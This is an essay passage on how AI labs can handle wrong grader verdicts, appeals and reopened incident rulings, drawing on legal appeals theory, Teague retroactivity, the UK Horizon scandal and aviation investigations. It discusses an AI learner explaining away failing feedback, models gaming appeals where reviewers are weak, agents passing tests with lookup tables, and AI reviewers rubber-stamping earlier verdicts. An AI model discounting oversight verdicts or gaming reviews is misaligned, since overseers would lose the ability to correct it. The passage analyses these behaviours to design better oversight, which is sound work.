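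### Who should have the authority to reinterpret

A learner that is allowed to reinterpret feedback can also explain it away. With the original error rates, a fail lowers the probability that a behavior is good from 0.7 to 0.13. If the learner decides that this grader fails good behavior as often as bad, the fail carries no information and the probability returns to 0.7. Demski's *Learning Normativity* warns of "malign reinterpretations of user feedback", and his *Recursive Quantilizers II* says that a partly trained system could easily stop listening to people on matters where it is sure they are mistaken.

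Demski's safeguard is to take feedback literally in the first round, so that direct feedback against a behavior rules out any candidate system that engages in it. How well this works depends on what later rounds do with the result. Jérémy, Adam Shimi and Joe Collman, who reviewed the agenda in 2021, noted that a process that judges itself depends heavily on its initial assumptions, and that such processes may not all reach the same conclusions about feedback.

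There is still a case for giving the learner some authority. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) proves that when a person sometimes gives mistaken orders, a robot that infers the person's preferences from those orders can do better than one that always obeys. The proof assumes that the robot has an accurate model of the person. A robot whose model leaves out something the person cares about obeys too rarely and can do worse than one that always obeys. Because such models are almost certain to be imperfect, Milli and colleagues advise erring on the side of obedience for now.

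Even a learner with an accurate model may have a reason to misuse the authority to discount verdicts. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike et al., 2020) describes a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. The mother will recommend banking, where success is worth 10 points, and the father will recommend medicine, where success is worth 1. A child who wants the most points asks the mother, and so chooses a goal instead of learning one. The paper calls such a process riggable and proposes making the goal depend only on facts that the learner can't influence. An agent that decides which verdicts on its own behavior to discount is in the same position as the child, because it gains by discounting the ones that fail it.

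In a later post, *complete feedback*, Demski suggests that a system should accept all the feedback it has already received but learn to distrust any future feedback it could get by manipulating people. This relies on trainers to notice manipulative tendencies and give feedback against them.

For now, overseers should hold the authority to reinterpret verdicts. The learner may be the first to notice that a grader is unreliable, and it should be able to report this, but the grader's revised error rate should come from an audit on cases that the learner neither chose nor produced for the audit. A separate system could also estimate how much evidence an old pass provides and leave the decision to people. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose a predictor that might suit this role. The real-world effects of its predictions would never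 feed back into its training, so that it has no stake in what happens. The argument for this design is only semi-formal, so a lab that tried it would still need to check the predictor's estimates against audits.

Overseers can also be biased. A developer eager to release a model has a motive to discount the fails and keep the passes. Applying each audited error rate to all of a grader's verdicts partly protects against this. In the worked example, the audit weakened both the fails as evidence against the model and the passes as evidence for it.

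## Appeals: using what the affected parties know

An audit can show roughly how many of a grader's verdicts are wrong, but not which ones. The people affected by a wrong verdict sometimes already know it is wrong. An engineer whose function fails a broken test can often spot the mistake within minutes, while a lab might have to reread hundreds of verdicts to find it. An appeal lets an affected person use this knowledge by asking a second reviewer, soon after the verdict, to reconsider it on the same record.

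In *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (1995), Steven Shavell, who teaches law and economics at Harvard, works out when this is worthwhile. He asks why a legal system should have appeals when it could spend the money on more accurate trials. Better trials cost more in every case, whereas an appeals court hears only the cases that losing parties bring to it. Like Friendly's filter for habeas petitions, this concentrates review where errors are likely. It is also why the losing party starts an appeal rather than the higher court, which does not know where to look.

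### The price that separates good appeals from bad ones

The theory needs losing parties who know whether the first court made an error, and an appeals court that is more accurate than the first. An appeal is then worth more to a party who suffered an error, because that party is more likely to win. Let $R_c$ be the expected gain from appealing a wrong decision, $R_n$ the expected gain from appealing a correct one, and $c$ what it costs the party to appeal. Shavell's *Reply to a Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"* (1996) gives the condition under which only wronged parties appeal. The state adds a fee $f$ (or pays a subsidy, in which case $f$ is negative) such that

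$$R_c > c + f > R_n$$

Suppose that a reversal is worth $10,000 to the loser, and that the appeals court reverses 80% of wrong decisions and 20% of correct ones. An appeal is then worth $8,000 on average to a party who was wrongly ruled against, and $2,000 to a party who lost correctly. If appealing costs $1,000, every loser appeals. Adding a fee of $3,000 raises the total cost to $4,000, so only wronged parties appeal. Any fee between $1,000 and $7,000 has the same effect. If lawyers charged $9,000 for an appeal, nobody would appeal unless the state paid part of the bill.

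No fee works if the appeals court does no better than chance, because then $R_c$ and $R_n$ are equal. A single fee can also fail when some losers have much more at stake than others. With the reversal rates above, it can separate wronged losers from the rest only if the largest stake is less than four times the smallest. Otherwise, some people with a lot to gain will appeal correct decisions, or some wronged people with little to gain will not appeal.

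Real appeals seem far from perfectly separating wrong verdicts from correct ones. In *On the Design of the Appeals Process*, Shavell (2010) reports that the United States has hundreds of thousands of appeals a year and that about three-quarters of them fail. Appellants don't pay their opponents' costs or the court's, so they tend to appeal too often. Fees could correct this in principle, but Shavell sees substantial obstacles, partly because officials lack the information to set them.

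Shavell's alternative is to offer appellants a cheap preliminary review as well as a full appeal. In the article's example, a full appeal costs society $100,000, a preliminary review costs $20,000, and a reversal is worth $250,000. The preliminary review shows that the chance of reversal is either 90% or 10%. On these figures, a case that starts with less than about a 23% chance of reversal isn't worth either review. Between 23% and about 69%, the preliminary review should come first, and above 69% the case should go straight to a full appeal. A lab could handle disputed code the same way, by having a script rerun the function on the contested input before any expert reads the whole transcript.

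### Should the appeal itself count as evidence?

If only wronged parties appeal, then every appealed decision is wrong. Schwartz (1995), in *A Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"*, argues that a rational judge would therefore reverse every appealed decision without studying the case. Once judges did that, every loser would appeal, and appeals would no longer distinguish wronged parties from other losers. Shavell's 1995 article had proposed that the rules of procedure forbid judges to infer an error from the appeal itself. Schwartz replies that this is not credible, since a judge who believes that appellants are right has no reason to ignore that belief when deciding a case.

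Shavell answers that courts do ignore the fact that a party appealed. The teachers of civil procedure he asked agreed that a judge who cited the bringing of an appeal as a reason for a ruling would be acting improperly, and that the ruling might be reversed. This shows that judges don't give the appeal as a reason, though it could still influence them. A lab can go further than a court and keep the reviewer from knowing which verdicts were appealed. It can mix appealed verdicts with randomly chosen ones that nobody appealed, and ask the reviewer to judge them all in the same way. If the lab also wants to let appellants argue their case, the reviewer can record a first opinion before reading the argument.

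Schwartz could think of only one reason a bad appeal might cost more than a good one, which is that a lawyer has to work harder to construct it. That difference in effort is probably small in court, but it can be large in software. Suppose one of the postage tests expects a price that contradicts the developer's own price list. An engineer whose function failed that test can point to the line in the list, while an engineer whose function is wrong has no such line. If a lab accepts only appeals that come with this kind of proof, the reviewer can reverse the verdict in every one of them without attracting bad appeals.

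Schwartz also objects that Shavell takes the cases that reach the first court as given. A more accurate trial court would attract fewer baseless lawsuits, so Shavell undervalues better trials. Shavell replies that even if every lawsuit had merit, the trial court could still set the damages wrong. Schwartz's point seems stronger for AI training than for courts. A weak grader rewards lookup tables, so training soon produces many more of them than it would with a strong grader. Better tests prevent this, whereas appeals come too late and, as explained below, mostly concern good work that was wrongly rejected.

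### Whether graders take more care when someone can appeal

Appeals correct errors after they happen, but *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* (Shavell, 2006) argues that the threat of an appeal can also prevent them. Suppose the correct award in a lawsuit is $100,000, an appeal costs each side $5,000, and the judge would like to give the plaintiff $130,000. The defendant will appeal any award above $105,000, so the judge awards $105,000. If the state covered the whole cost of appeals, the judge would have to award exactly $100,000 to avoid one. In both cases the threat limits the award without changing the judge's bias or requiring the courts to hear an appeal.

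Random checks can also discipline a judge, but somebody has to carry them out. With a 10% chance of a check, a judge who gains 10 units from a biased decision will decide correctly only if the penalty is at least 90 units. Shavell describes an appeal as monitoring from below by someone informed, and a random check as monitoring from above by someone uninformed. Either can turn out better. When judges can't predict who will appeal, some appeals take place, and they may cost more than the better decisions are worth.

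This theory assumes that judges want to avoid appeals. Chopard, Marion and Roussey (2014), in *Does the Appeals Process Lower the Occurrence of Legal Errors?*, consider judges who also care about the final outcome. For example, a judge might suffer 10 units of distress when the final outcome is wrong, and the appeals court might correct half of all errors. If the embarrassment of a reversal causes 4 units of distress, the expected distress from a mistake falls from 10 to 7 once appeals exist, since half the time the judge suffers 4 instead of 10. The judge then has less reason to be careful. If a reversal causes 16 units, the expected distress rises to 13 and the judge tries harder. The overall effect on errors is ambiguous, partly because in criminal law the accuracy of verdicts also affects how many people commit crimes.

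Feess and Sarel (2015), in *Judicial effort and the appeal system*, compare such a judge to someone typing on a phone with auto-correct. They point out that the result in Chopard and colleagues' paper assumes that nobody appeals a correct decision and that the quality of the first judge's work doesn't affect the second judge. Without these assumptions, they find that all judges work harder when appeals exist, whatever their motives, if careful work by the first judge improves the accuracy of the appeal at least as much as it improves the first decision. Otherwise, the effect depends on whether judges care enough about their reputation relative to the outcome.

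None of these papers measures how hard judges work. Feess and Sarel had designed a laboratory experiment but had not run it when they circulated the draft. Still, their result suggests that labs could benefit from asking human graders to note which lines of a transcript decided the score. A reviewer can't build on a score alone. With those notes, a grader's careful work makes the review more accurate, and by Feess and Sarel's argument, graders then have less reason to leave the effort to the reviewer.

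### What happens when reviewers make mistakes too

Appeals can make matters worse if the reviewers aren't good enough. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) measured how well people check an AI judge. Twelve experts with teaching experience rated 12 educational videos, then saw an AI judge's scores and reasons and stated on a five-point scale how far they agreed with each. The researchers had secretly replaced some of the scores with wrong ones, at least two points away from the judge's real score. The experts disagreed with 44% of these planted errors and 10% of the correct scores. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off.

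Suppose a lab has 1,000 verdicts, 100 of them wrong, and overturns every verdict that a reviewer of this quality disagrees with. If the reviewer checks all 1,000, the lab corrects 44 of the wrong verdicts but wrongly overturns 90 of the 900 right ones. It ends up with 56 + 90 = 146 errors, 46 more than it started with.

With a catch rate $h$ and a false-alarm rate $a$, review reduces the total only if the share of wrong verdicts among those under review exceeds

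$$\frac{a}{h + a} = \frac{0.10}{0.44 + 0.10} \approx 18.5\%$$

The threshold applies when both kinds of error are equally harmful. If overturning a correct verdict does three times as much harm as leaving a wrong one in place, the threshold rises to about 41%.

Appeals can lift the share above the threshold even if the reviewer doesn't improve. The table shows what happens to the same 1,000 verdicts when different groups appeal.

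| Who appeals | Verdicts reviewed | Share wrong | Corrected | Spoiled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | – | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Everybody | 1,000 | 10% | 44 | 90 | 146 |
| 80% of the wronged, 50% of the rest | 530 | 15% | 35 | 45 | 110 |
| 80% of the wronged, 10% of the rest | 170 | 47% | 35 | 9 | 74 |
| Only the wronged, and all of them | 100 | 100% | 44 | 0 | 56 |

When one verdict in ten is wrong at the start, wronged parties must be a little more than twice as likely to appeal as everyone else for review to help. This is a modest requirement, but it isn't met if appeals are free and every losing party appeals. Even if every wrong verdict were appealed and no correct one were, 56 errors would remain, because the reviewer misses more than half of the errors it is shown.

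These numbers are illustrative and come from a small study of teaching videos. A reviewer of code with a good set of tests should do much better. An appellant who says where the error is may also raise the catch rate, although a skilled one may talk the reviewer into new mistakes. Reviewers can also disagree with a verdict without changing it. The experts revised their own ratings in only 21% of the cases with a planted error, barely more often than in the cases with a correct AI score (17%). A lab that wants valid appeals to succeed may need a rule for what happens after a reviewer disagrees.

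### AI systems as reviewers

A lab with thousands of appeals will be tempted to give them to an AI system. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in roles that involve checking other people's work. In one test, the model played a judge in a real US Supreme Court case. The researchers inserted a false statement, usually about what the lower court had decided, into one side's arguments and left the correct record available. The models repeated the false statement as fact in only 2.9% of 3,832 rulings. But they named the error and rejected it in only 9% of rulings with ordinary instructions, and in 25% with instructions that spelled out a judge's duties. The models differed widely. Claude Opus 5 corrected the error in 53% of rulings with ordinary instructions and 84% with the more detailed ones.

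A ruling can be sound even if it doesn't mention an error, and some models may have avoided the false statement because they remembered the case. But in an appeal, if the reviewer reaches the right result without saying what was wrong with the first verdict, nobody learns that the same mistake may affect other verdicts, and the appellant can't tell whether the reviewer considered the complaint.

In another test, one agent read the reviews of a scientific paper and recommended whether to accept it, and a second agent made the final decision with the same material. The researchers arranged for most reviews to be vague and to argue against the real conference's decision. The second agent agreed with the first in 933 of 944 cases. When its instructions told it to overrule any recommendation that merely counted votes, it still agreed in 891 of 939. Some of that agreement may have been warranted,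 but the researchers found that the first agent's tendency to follow the vague majority carried over almost unchanged into the final decisions. A second tier that sees the first tier's answer and rarely changes it adds cost without correcting much.

Shavell similarly warned in a 2006 article that appeals to human judges are worthless if the appeals judge has the same preferences as the trial judge. A lab should therefore be wary of letting a model hear appeals against its own verdicts or those of a closely related model. The lab can hide the first verdict from the reviewer. It can also plant known errors among the appeals to measure the reviewer's catch rate and false-alarm rate before letting it overturn anything.

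### Anthropic's appeals against account bans

AI companies already handle appeals on a large scale, but these concern the behavior of their users, not their models. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) reports that the company banned 11.4 million accounts from January to June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. In the previous six months, the company banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans.

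| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Appeals per 100 bans | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 3.3% | 10.6% |

The number of bans grew almost eightfold and the share of users who appealed hardly changed, but the success rate of appeals tripled. Anthropic's bans may have become three times less accurate, the reviewers may have become more generous, or the company may have begun to ban a different kind of user. Some of the appeals may also concern bans from the previous period.

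We also can't tell from the 10.6% how many bans were wrong. The owners of about 96 or 97 of every 100 banned accounts never appealed. Some were presumably guilty and knew it, while others may have been innocent and opened an account with a competitor. The error rate among all bans would be far below 10.6% if everyone who didn't appeal deserved the ban, but it could be higher if many wrongly banned owners gave up in frustration.

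The reviewers' own mistakes add to the uncertainty. Reviewers who caught 44% of wrong bans and never reversed a right one would overturn 10.6% of appeals if about 24% of the appealed bans were wrong. If they also reversed 10% of the right ones, they would overturn 10.6% of appeals when under 2% of the bans were wrong. (Anthropic's reviewers can't have had a false-alarm rate of 10% in late 2025, since they overturned only 3.3% of appeals.) Before anyone could turn an overturn rate into an error rate, Anthropic would have to publish how its reviewers perform on bans already known to be right or wrong, and the results of reviewing a random sample of unappealed bans.

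The figures also leave out every account that Anthropic should have banned and didn't. The owners of those accounts have no reason to complain.

### Who would appeal an AI verdict?

Shavell suggests that something like an appeal can work outside the courts when a third person is in a position to know what happened, can report it credibly, and has a motive to do so. The first two conditions often hold in AI oversight. The agent that wrote the postage function has the lookup table in its transcript, and anyone can check a report of it by reading the code. The third condition is a problem because a developer gains from overturning any adverse evaluation verdict, correct or not, and so does a model in training if a successful appeal raises its reward.

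A fee could in theory deter appeals against correct fails. If a pass is worth one point of reward, and the reviewer overturns 44% of wrong fails and 10% of correct ones, then a fee between 0.10 and 0.44 points would make only the wrong fails worth appealing. This requires a model that can tell whether it deserved to fail. A model that can't will appeal whenever its average chance of success is worth the fee, and over many rounds it may learn to appeal where the reviewer is weak instead of where the grader was wrong. A fee is also hard to set for developers. If a failed evaluation delays a release and the delay costs $50 million, then with the same reviewer even an appeal against a correct fail is worth $5 million, and a fee above that would shut out smaller companies with sound complaints. Requiring proof of a specific error, such as the contradictory price list, is better than charging a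 fee.

None of this brings false passes up for review. In Shavell's 2006 analysis, the possibility of appeal by either litigant restrains the judge, and if only one of them can appeal, nothing restrains decisions in that party's favor. Ordinary US criminal procedure has this gap, since prosecutors can't normally appeal an acquittal. France has let both sides appeal in serious criminal cases since 2001, according to Chopard and colleagues. AI oversight has the same gap for false passes like the postage function. The agent passed and the developer got a better score, so neither has much reason to appeal, and the customers who will pay the wrong postage don't yet know that the verdict exists.

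Appeals can even increase the number of false passes. Take 1,000 verdicts again, this time with 600 passes and 400 fails, and 50 errors in each group. Suppose that 40 of the 50 wrong fails are appealed, along with 35 of the 350 correct fails. The reviewer with the 44% catch rate reverses about 18 of the wrong fails, but also 3 or 4 of the correct ones, which become new false passes. Total errors fall from 100 to about 86, while false passes rise from 50 to between 53 and 54. Graders who want to avoid reversals also have an incentive to pass everything, since that would avoid all of them. A lab should therefore never use the overturn rate alone to judge its annotators or to train an AI judge.

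One remedy is to involve someone who has a reason to contest a false pass. Shavell mentions that companies that fail to win a US government contract can protest the award to a special board. Competitors on a public benchmark are in a similar position, because a rival's false pass pushes them down the ranking. If the organizers published the transcripts, competitors could search them for lookup tables. They would also have a motive to challenge honest passes, so they too should have to prove a specific violation. Training labels are private and far too numerous for this approach, but a lab could pay a separate team for each bad pass the team demonstrates.

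Such opponents will look where they expect to find something, so the lab still needs random audits to learn how many false passes there are in total. The reviewer's own errors make this harder. In the example, 50 of 600 passes are wrong, or 8.3%, well below the 18.5% threshold, so a lab that overturned every pass this reviewer flagged in a random sample would add more errors than it removed. The lab can still use the flags to estimate the error rate by subtracting the false alarms it expects. But if it audited 300 passes from a large pool, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points either way, too wide to distinguish 8% from zero. Reducing the margin to about 3 points would take several thousand audits.

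A more accurate check changes this. If running the function on parcels the agent has never seen catches 90% of bad passes and wrongly flags 1% of good ones, overturning the flagged verdicts helps wherever more than about 1.1% of passes are wrong. So labs should use their most accurate checks on random samples of passes. Weaker reviewers can hear the appeals, because the appellants have already done much of the searching.

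## Reopening closed rulings, and how this applies to AI incidents

People discover some errors only after the time for appeals has passed and others have acted on the verdict, as happened with the postage function. Reopening means reconsidering a closed verdict because of something learned later. Institutions usually require a better reason to reopen a verdict than to hear an appeal.

### When a US court will reopen a judgment

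Rule 60(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lists the grounds on which a US federal court may set aside a final judgment. A party must ask within a "reasonable time", and for three of the grounds also within a year.

| Ground | Outer limit | Comparable problem in an AI incident ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake or excusable neglect | One year | The investigator misread a log |
| New evidence that a diligent party could not have found earlier | One year | A victim recovers records of a break-in |
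| Fraud or misconduct by the other side | One year | The team under investigation withheld transcripts |
| The judgment is void | None fixed | Whoever closed the case had no authority to do so |
| The judgment is already satisfied, rests on one that a court has since reversed, or would be unfair to keep enforcing | None fixed | The ruling relied on an earlier ruling that the lab has withdrawn |
| Any other reason that justifies relief | None fixed | Something nobody foresaw |

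The rule on new evidence covers only evidence that a party could not have found "with reasonable diligence" in time to ask for a new trial, normally within 28 days of the judgment. This gives both sides a reason to search thoroughly before the trial. Otherwise a party could hold back a document, see how the trial went, and produce it after losing. The one-year limit also applies to complaints that the judge misread the law, because the Supreme Court held in *Kemp v. United States* (2022) that a judge's legal error is a "mistake".

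The last ground could cover almost any reason, so courts require "extraordinary circumstances". In the Supreme Court's *BLOM Bank SAL v. Honickman* (2025), victims of Hamas attacks and their families had sued a bank for aiding the attackers. The trial judge found that their complaint alleged too little, and they repeatedly declined to add to it. An appeals court then ruled that the judge had used too strict a standard but that the complaint failed even under the right one. The plaintiffs asked to reopen the case to add facts that would meet the corrected standard. The trial judge refused, and the Supreme Court upheld the refusal. A later development in the law rarely counts as extraordinary, and a party who wants relief should not be to blame for the delay.

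The Supreme Court illustrated the standard with two older cases about people who had lost their US citizenship. One was ill, in jail and without a lawyer when the judgment was entered, and the Court let him reopen it. The other had a lawyer and a trial but decided not to appeal, partly because of the expense. He asked to reopen the judgment four years later, and the Court refused.

In *Coney Island Auto Parts Unlimited, Inc. v. Burton* (2026), the Supreme Court held that a party must ask to reopen a judgment within a "reasonable time," even if the judgment was void. A bankrupt company had sued an auto parts business over $50,000 in unpaid invoices, allegedly without delivering the court papers properly. The business never responded and lost by default in 2015. Its chief executive learned of the judgment from a letter in 2016, but the business challenged it only after a marshal took money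 from its bank account in 2021. The Court added that a defendant who doesn't yet know about a judgment might reasonably wait, so delay counts against a party mostly after it learns of the problem.

Labs could adopt that last principle unchanged and require anyone who learns that an incident ruling may be wrong to report it promptly. The diligence requirement fits less well. In a lawsuit, the party who failed to look for evidence usually bears the loss. But if a lab's investigator carelessly misses a break-in and the lab refuses to reopen the ruling, the company whose systems the agent entered bears the loss instead. So a lab could reasonably demand diligence from a team that produces late evidence to clear itself, but it should accept late evidence of harm from anyone.

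### Whether a new rule reaches old cases

Sometimes the standard changes while the facts stay the same. Lawyers call this the problem of retroactivity. For example, the agent in the first section read the test files in March, when the developer allowed it, but was reviewed in June, after the developer had stopped allowing it.

From 1965, the US Supreme Court decided for each new rule whether to apply it to earlier cases, weighing the rule's purpose, how far people had relied on the old rule, and the effect on the justice system. The results were erratic. For example, the Court threw out Ernesto Miranda's conviction because the police had not warned him of his rights, but refused to apply the same rule to a defendant named Johnson, whose ordinary appeal was still open. In 1987 the Court decided that a new rule of criminal procedure applies to every case still on ordinary appeal.

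Two years later, the Supreme Court's *Teague v. Lane* (1989) dealt with closed cases. An all-white jury had convicted Teague, a Black man, after the prosecutor used all ten of his peremptory challenges (objections to a juror that need no reason) to remove Black jurors. Another case, *Batson v. Kentucky*, later made such discrimination easier to prove, but Teague's conviction had become final two and a half years before that. The Court refused to apply *Batson* to him, and four justices set out a general approach that later became the law. Under it, new rules of criminal procedure do not reach convictions that are already final, with two exceptions:

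- The new rule puts the conduct itself beyond the reach of criminal law. Turner (2014), in *A New Approach to the Teague Doctrine*, gives the example of a gambler convicted of failing to register for a tax, before the Court decided that the government couldn't punish people for that.
- The new rule is a "watershed" without which an accurate conviction is much less likely.

The justices argued mainly from the purpose of habeas corpus. The threat of later review gives trial courts a reason to follow the Constitution, but a court can follow only the law that exists at the time. Overturning a conviction under a later rule punishes state courts that did nothing wrong and forces the state to defend trials that met the standards of their day.

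Turner points out that the results can be arbitrary. A defendant whose conviction became final one day before *Batson* could not rely on it, even if everyone agreed that the prosecutor had discriminated. Turner accepts that the doctrine has some logic when a federal court is reviewing a state court's ruling on the prisoner's claim, but objects mainly that courts also apply it when no court has ever considered the claim. Justice John Marshall Harlan, whose ideas the Court adopted, had assumed that the prisoner got a fair chance to raise the argument the first time.

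Another criticism concerns accuracy. In 1969 Harlan thought every new rule that significantly improved fact-finding should apply to old cases. He abandoned this view two years later, partly because he could not separate rules that improve accuracy from rules that serve other values. *Teague* kept a narrow version of it in its watershed exception, but the Court never found a new rule that qualified. *Reliability First, Finality Second* (2021) urged the Court to focus on whether a rule makes verdicts more reliable, instead of whether it is as momentous as the right to a lawyer.

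The Court ruled the other way a month later in *Edwards v. Vannoy*, reproduced by FindLaw. A Louisiana jury had convicted Thedrick Edwards by votes of 11 to 1 and 10 to 2. After his conviction became final, the Court ruled that juries must be unanimous in serious cases. It declined to apply that rule to Edwards and abolished the watershed exception, reasoning that an exception nobody could meet gave prisoners false hope. The ABA Journal's *Requirement for jury unanimity in serious cases isn't retroactive, Supreme Court rules* cites an estimate that as many as 1,500 Louisiana prisoners lost their chance of a new trial. Justice Elena Kagan objected in dissent that the majority had discarded a precedent with "barely a reason given".

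The majority had a point about the burden on the state, which would have had to retry old crimes. The case also shows that a flawed procedure can reach a correct result, since Edwards had confessed on video. Harlan couldn't measure whether a new courtroom procedure made verdicts more accurate, but a lab can run an old and a new grader on the same cases with known answers and compare their error rates. If the new grader is clearly better at establishing what an agent did, the lab has a good reason to use it on old transcripts. If a new rule only changes what agents may do, *Teague* is the better model, and the lab should judge the grader and the people involved by the rule in force when they acted.

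The gambler's case also has a counterpart in AI oversight. Suppose a lab logs an incident because an agent contacted an outside website, and later decides such contact is harmless. The lab should clear the old entry, because keeping it would make the agent's record look worse for something the lab no longer objects to.

### Horizon: reversing hundreds of verdicts at once

Rule 60(b) and habeas corpus reopen one case at a time. This works badly when the same faulty instrument has led to hundreds of verdicts, as happened in the UK with an accounting program called Horizon.

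Subpostmasters run most post offices in Britain under contract with the state-owned Post Office. From around 2000 they kept their accounts on Horizon, software that recorded each sale and calculated how much money the branch should have. If the branch had less, the Post Office held the subpostmaster responsible. It prosecuted many of them itself for theft, fraud or false accounting, and other authorities prosecuted more. Many of the shortfalls were software errors. Defendants had trouble proving this because English courts presume that a computer is working properly unless there is evidence that it isn't, and the Post Office had most of the evidence. According to the Solicitors Journal's *The Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Bill will do little to salvage*, the prosecutions relied on a blanket denial that the system was faulty or that anyone could alter its data remotely.

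In 2019 the High Court found that Horizon was unreliable, but this did not overturn any convictions. Each person still had to appeal, and a court had to examine how much the prosecution had depended on Horizon. In 2021, for example, the Court of Appeal cleared 39 people in a single judgment but upheld the convictions of three others, because it found that Horizon data was not essential to the cases against them. Solicitors Journal reported that more than four years after the High Court's ruling, courts had quashed fewer than 100 convictions.

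Parliament then overturned the rest itself. The *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024* quashed convictions "on a blanket basis", without an examination of the evidence in any of them. A conviction qualified if it met conditions that an official could check from the file:

- The charge was theft, fraud, false accounting or a related offence.
- The alleged offence took place between September 1996 and the end of 2018.
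- The person worked in a post office and the charge concerned that work.
- The branch was using Horizon at the time.

Section 7 of the Act treats these people as if a court had quashed their convictions on appeal. They did not need to apply, and section 4 requires the government to take reasonable steps to find the convictions and notify the people concerned. The Act covered England, Wales and Northern Ireland. Scotland passed its own *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences (Scotland) Act 2024* a few weeks later. According to the Post Office's *Assistance for appealing convictions*, legislation has cleared hundreds of people.

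The obvious objection is that the Act also clears any subpostmaster who did steal from a branch that used Horizon. A rough calculation shows what Parliament gained. Suppose that 500 convictions remained, 400 of them wrong, and that courts could review 25 a year, about the pace they had managed. The reviews would take 20 years, and the 400 innocent people would wait ten years on average, or 4,000 years in total. The Act ends that wait immediately, but in this example it also clears 100 guilty people.

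More generally, suppose that leaving a wrong conviction in place does $k$ times as much harm as clearing a guilty person. If the only choice is between reversing every conviction and reversing none, reversal does less harm whenever the share of wrong convictions is greater than

$$\frac{1}{1 + k}$$

With $k = 10$, the threshold is about 9%. Case-by-case review is better than either choice if reviewers can do it quickly and accurately, but it was slow here, and many of the records were decades old.

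The government also limited the harm from clearing guilty people by putting a condition on compensation. Post Office Scandal's *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act becomes law* reports that the Act opened the way to at least £600,000 in compensation for each person. The Act cleared people's records automatically, but to claim the money they had to sign a statement that they had not committed the offence, and a false statement could lead to a prosecution for fraud.

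The Act leaves out convictions that the Court of Appeal had already considered, although it preserves the right to appeal again. As a result, someone who appealed and lost may still have a conviction, while someone who never appealed does not, even if the case against them was equally weak. Parliament could defend the exclusion as respect for the courts, since a judge had looked at those cases individually. A lab that combines individual and bulk review should check that people who complain early don't end up worse off than people who said nothing.

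Bulk reversal often has fewer drawbacks for AI verdicts, and a lab also has an option that Parliament lacked. Criminal law presumes innocence, so quashing a conviction leaves a person legally innocent. A lab that loses confidence in a test can withdraw the test's verdicts and mark each run "not determined". This would remove the postage function's pass from the record of good behavior, but it would also remove the passes of honest functions until a better test had checked them.

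### How air accident investigators reopen their findings

Aviation has a looser rule for reopening cases than courts do. The UN's aviation agency, ICAO, sets the international standard for accident investigations in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention. Annex 13 requires the country that conducted an investigation to reopen it if "new and significant evidence" becomes available. If another country started the investigation, that country has to consent. The rule sets no deadline and applies even if investigators could have found the evidence earlier.

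In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and decides their probable cause. The NTSB's *Rules of Practice in Transportation* (2015) updated its procedure for challenging those findings. According to FindLaw's copy of the regulation, petitioners must have taken part in the investigation or have a direct interest in it, and must either present new evidence or show that the findings are mistaken. A petition based on new evidence must identify it, support it with sworn statements or documents where possible, and explain why it was not available before, which requires some diligence from petitioners.

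These petitions sometimes succeed. JD Supra's *NTSB Petitions for Reconsideration* describes how the NTSB changed its findings and probable cause for the 2018 crash of a Cessna Citation near Memphis, Indiana. The article praises the agency for treating its reports as neither "final" nor "infallible", the two words Justice Jackson applied to the Supreme Court.

Aviation can be this open to revision partly because its investigators don't assign blame. Annex 13 makes prevention the sole objective, and US law keeps the NTSB's reports out of lawsuits for damages. When the NTSB revises a finding about a crash, nobody automatically goes to prison or has to return money. An AI lab can get a similar benefit by separating its finding about an incident's cause from any decision to discipline an engineer. Investigators can then revise the finding without reopening the disciplinary decision each time,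 and the engineer has less reason to fight every revision.

Mondaq's *Greasing the Wheels of Safety* explains that US courts will not review how the NTSB answers a petition, so the agency makes the final decision about its own mistakes. This weakness would be worse in a lab that investigates its own model, because the lab has a commercial interest in the answer, while the NTSB is at least independent of the airlines and manufacturers it investigates. Someone outside the lab, such as a company whose systems the agent broke into, should therefore be able to require a written answer to new evidence, and perhaps a second opinion from an independent investigator.

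### Incident reports written before the facts are known

Laws on AI incidents set much shorter deadlines than aviation rules do. Annex 13 gives investigators 30 days for a preliminary report and sets a target of one year for the final one. An AI developer may have to report within 15 days, or within three.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. The provider must report a serious incident to the authorities once it has established that its system caused or probably caused the incident, and at most 15 days after learning of it. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. To meet these deadlines, the provider may submit an incomplete report and follow it with a complete one. Until it has informed the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect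 a later evaluation of the causes. This rule is as useful for reopening as the deadlines, because nobody can reinvestigate an incident if the provider has already overwritten the model that caused it.

Since August 2025 the Act has separately required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for these developers, they send an initial report, update the authorities at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and then send a final report within 60 days.

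California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A developer that learns more after filing "may file an amended report". Because amending is optional, developers have less reason to correct a report that understated the harm than one that overstated it, although the law separately prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Requiring developers to correct significant errors would close this gap.

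New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. In the version the legislature first passed in June 2025, that period could start as soon as a developer knew enough for a "reasonable belief" that an incident had occurred, and the report needed only a date, the reasons the event qualified, and a short, plain description. Legislators have since amended the act, but a three-day deadline still fits a first alert better than a finding about causes.

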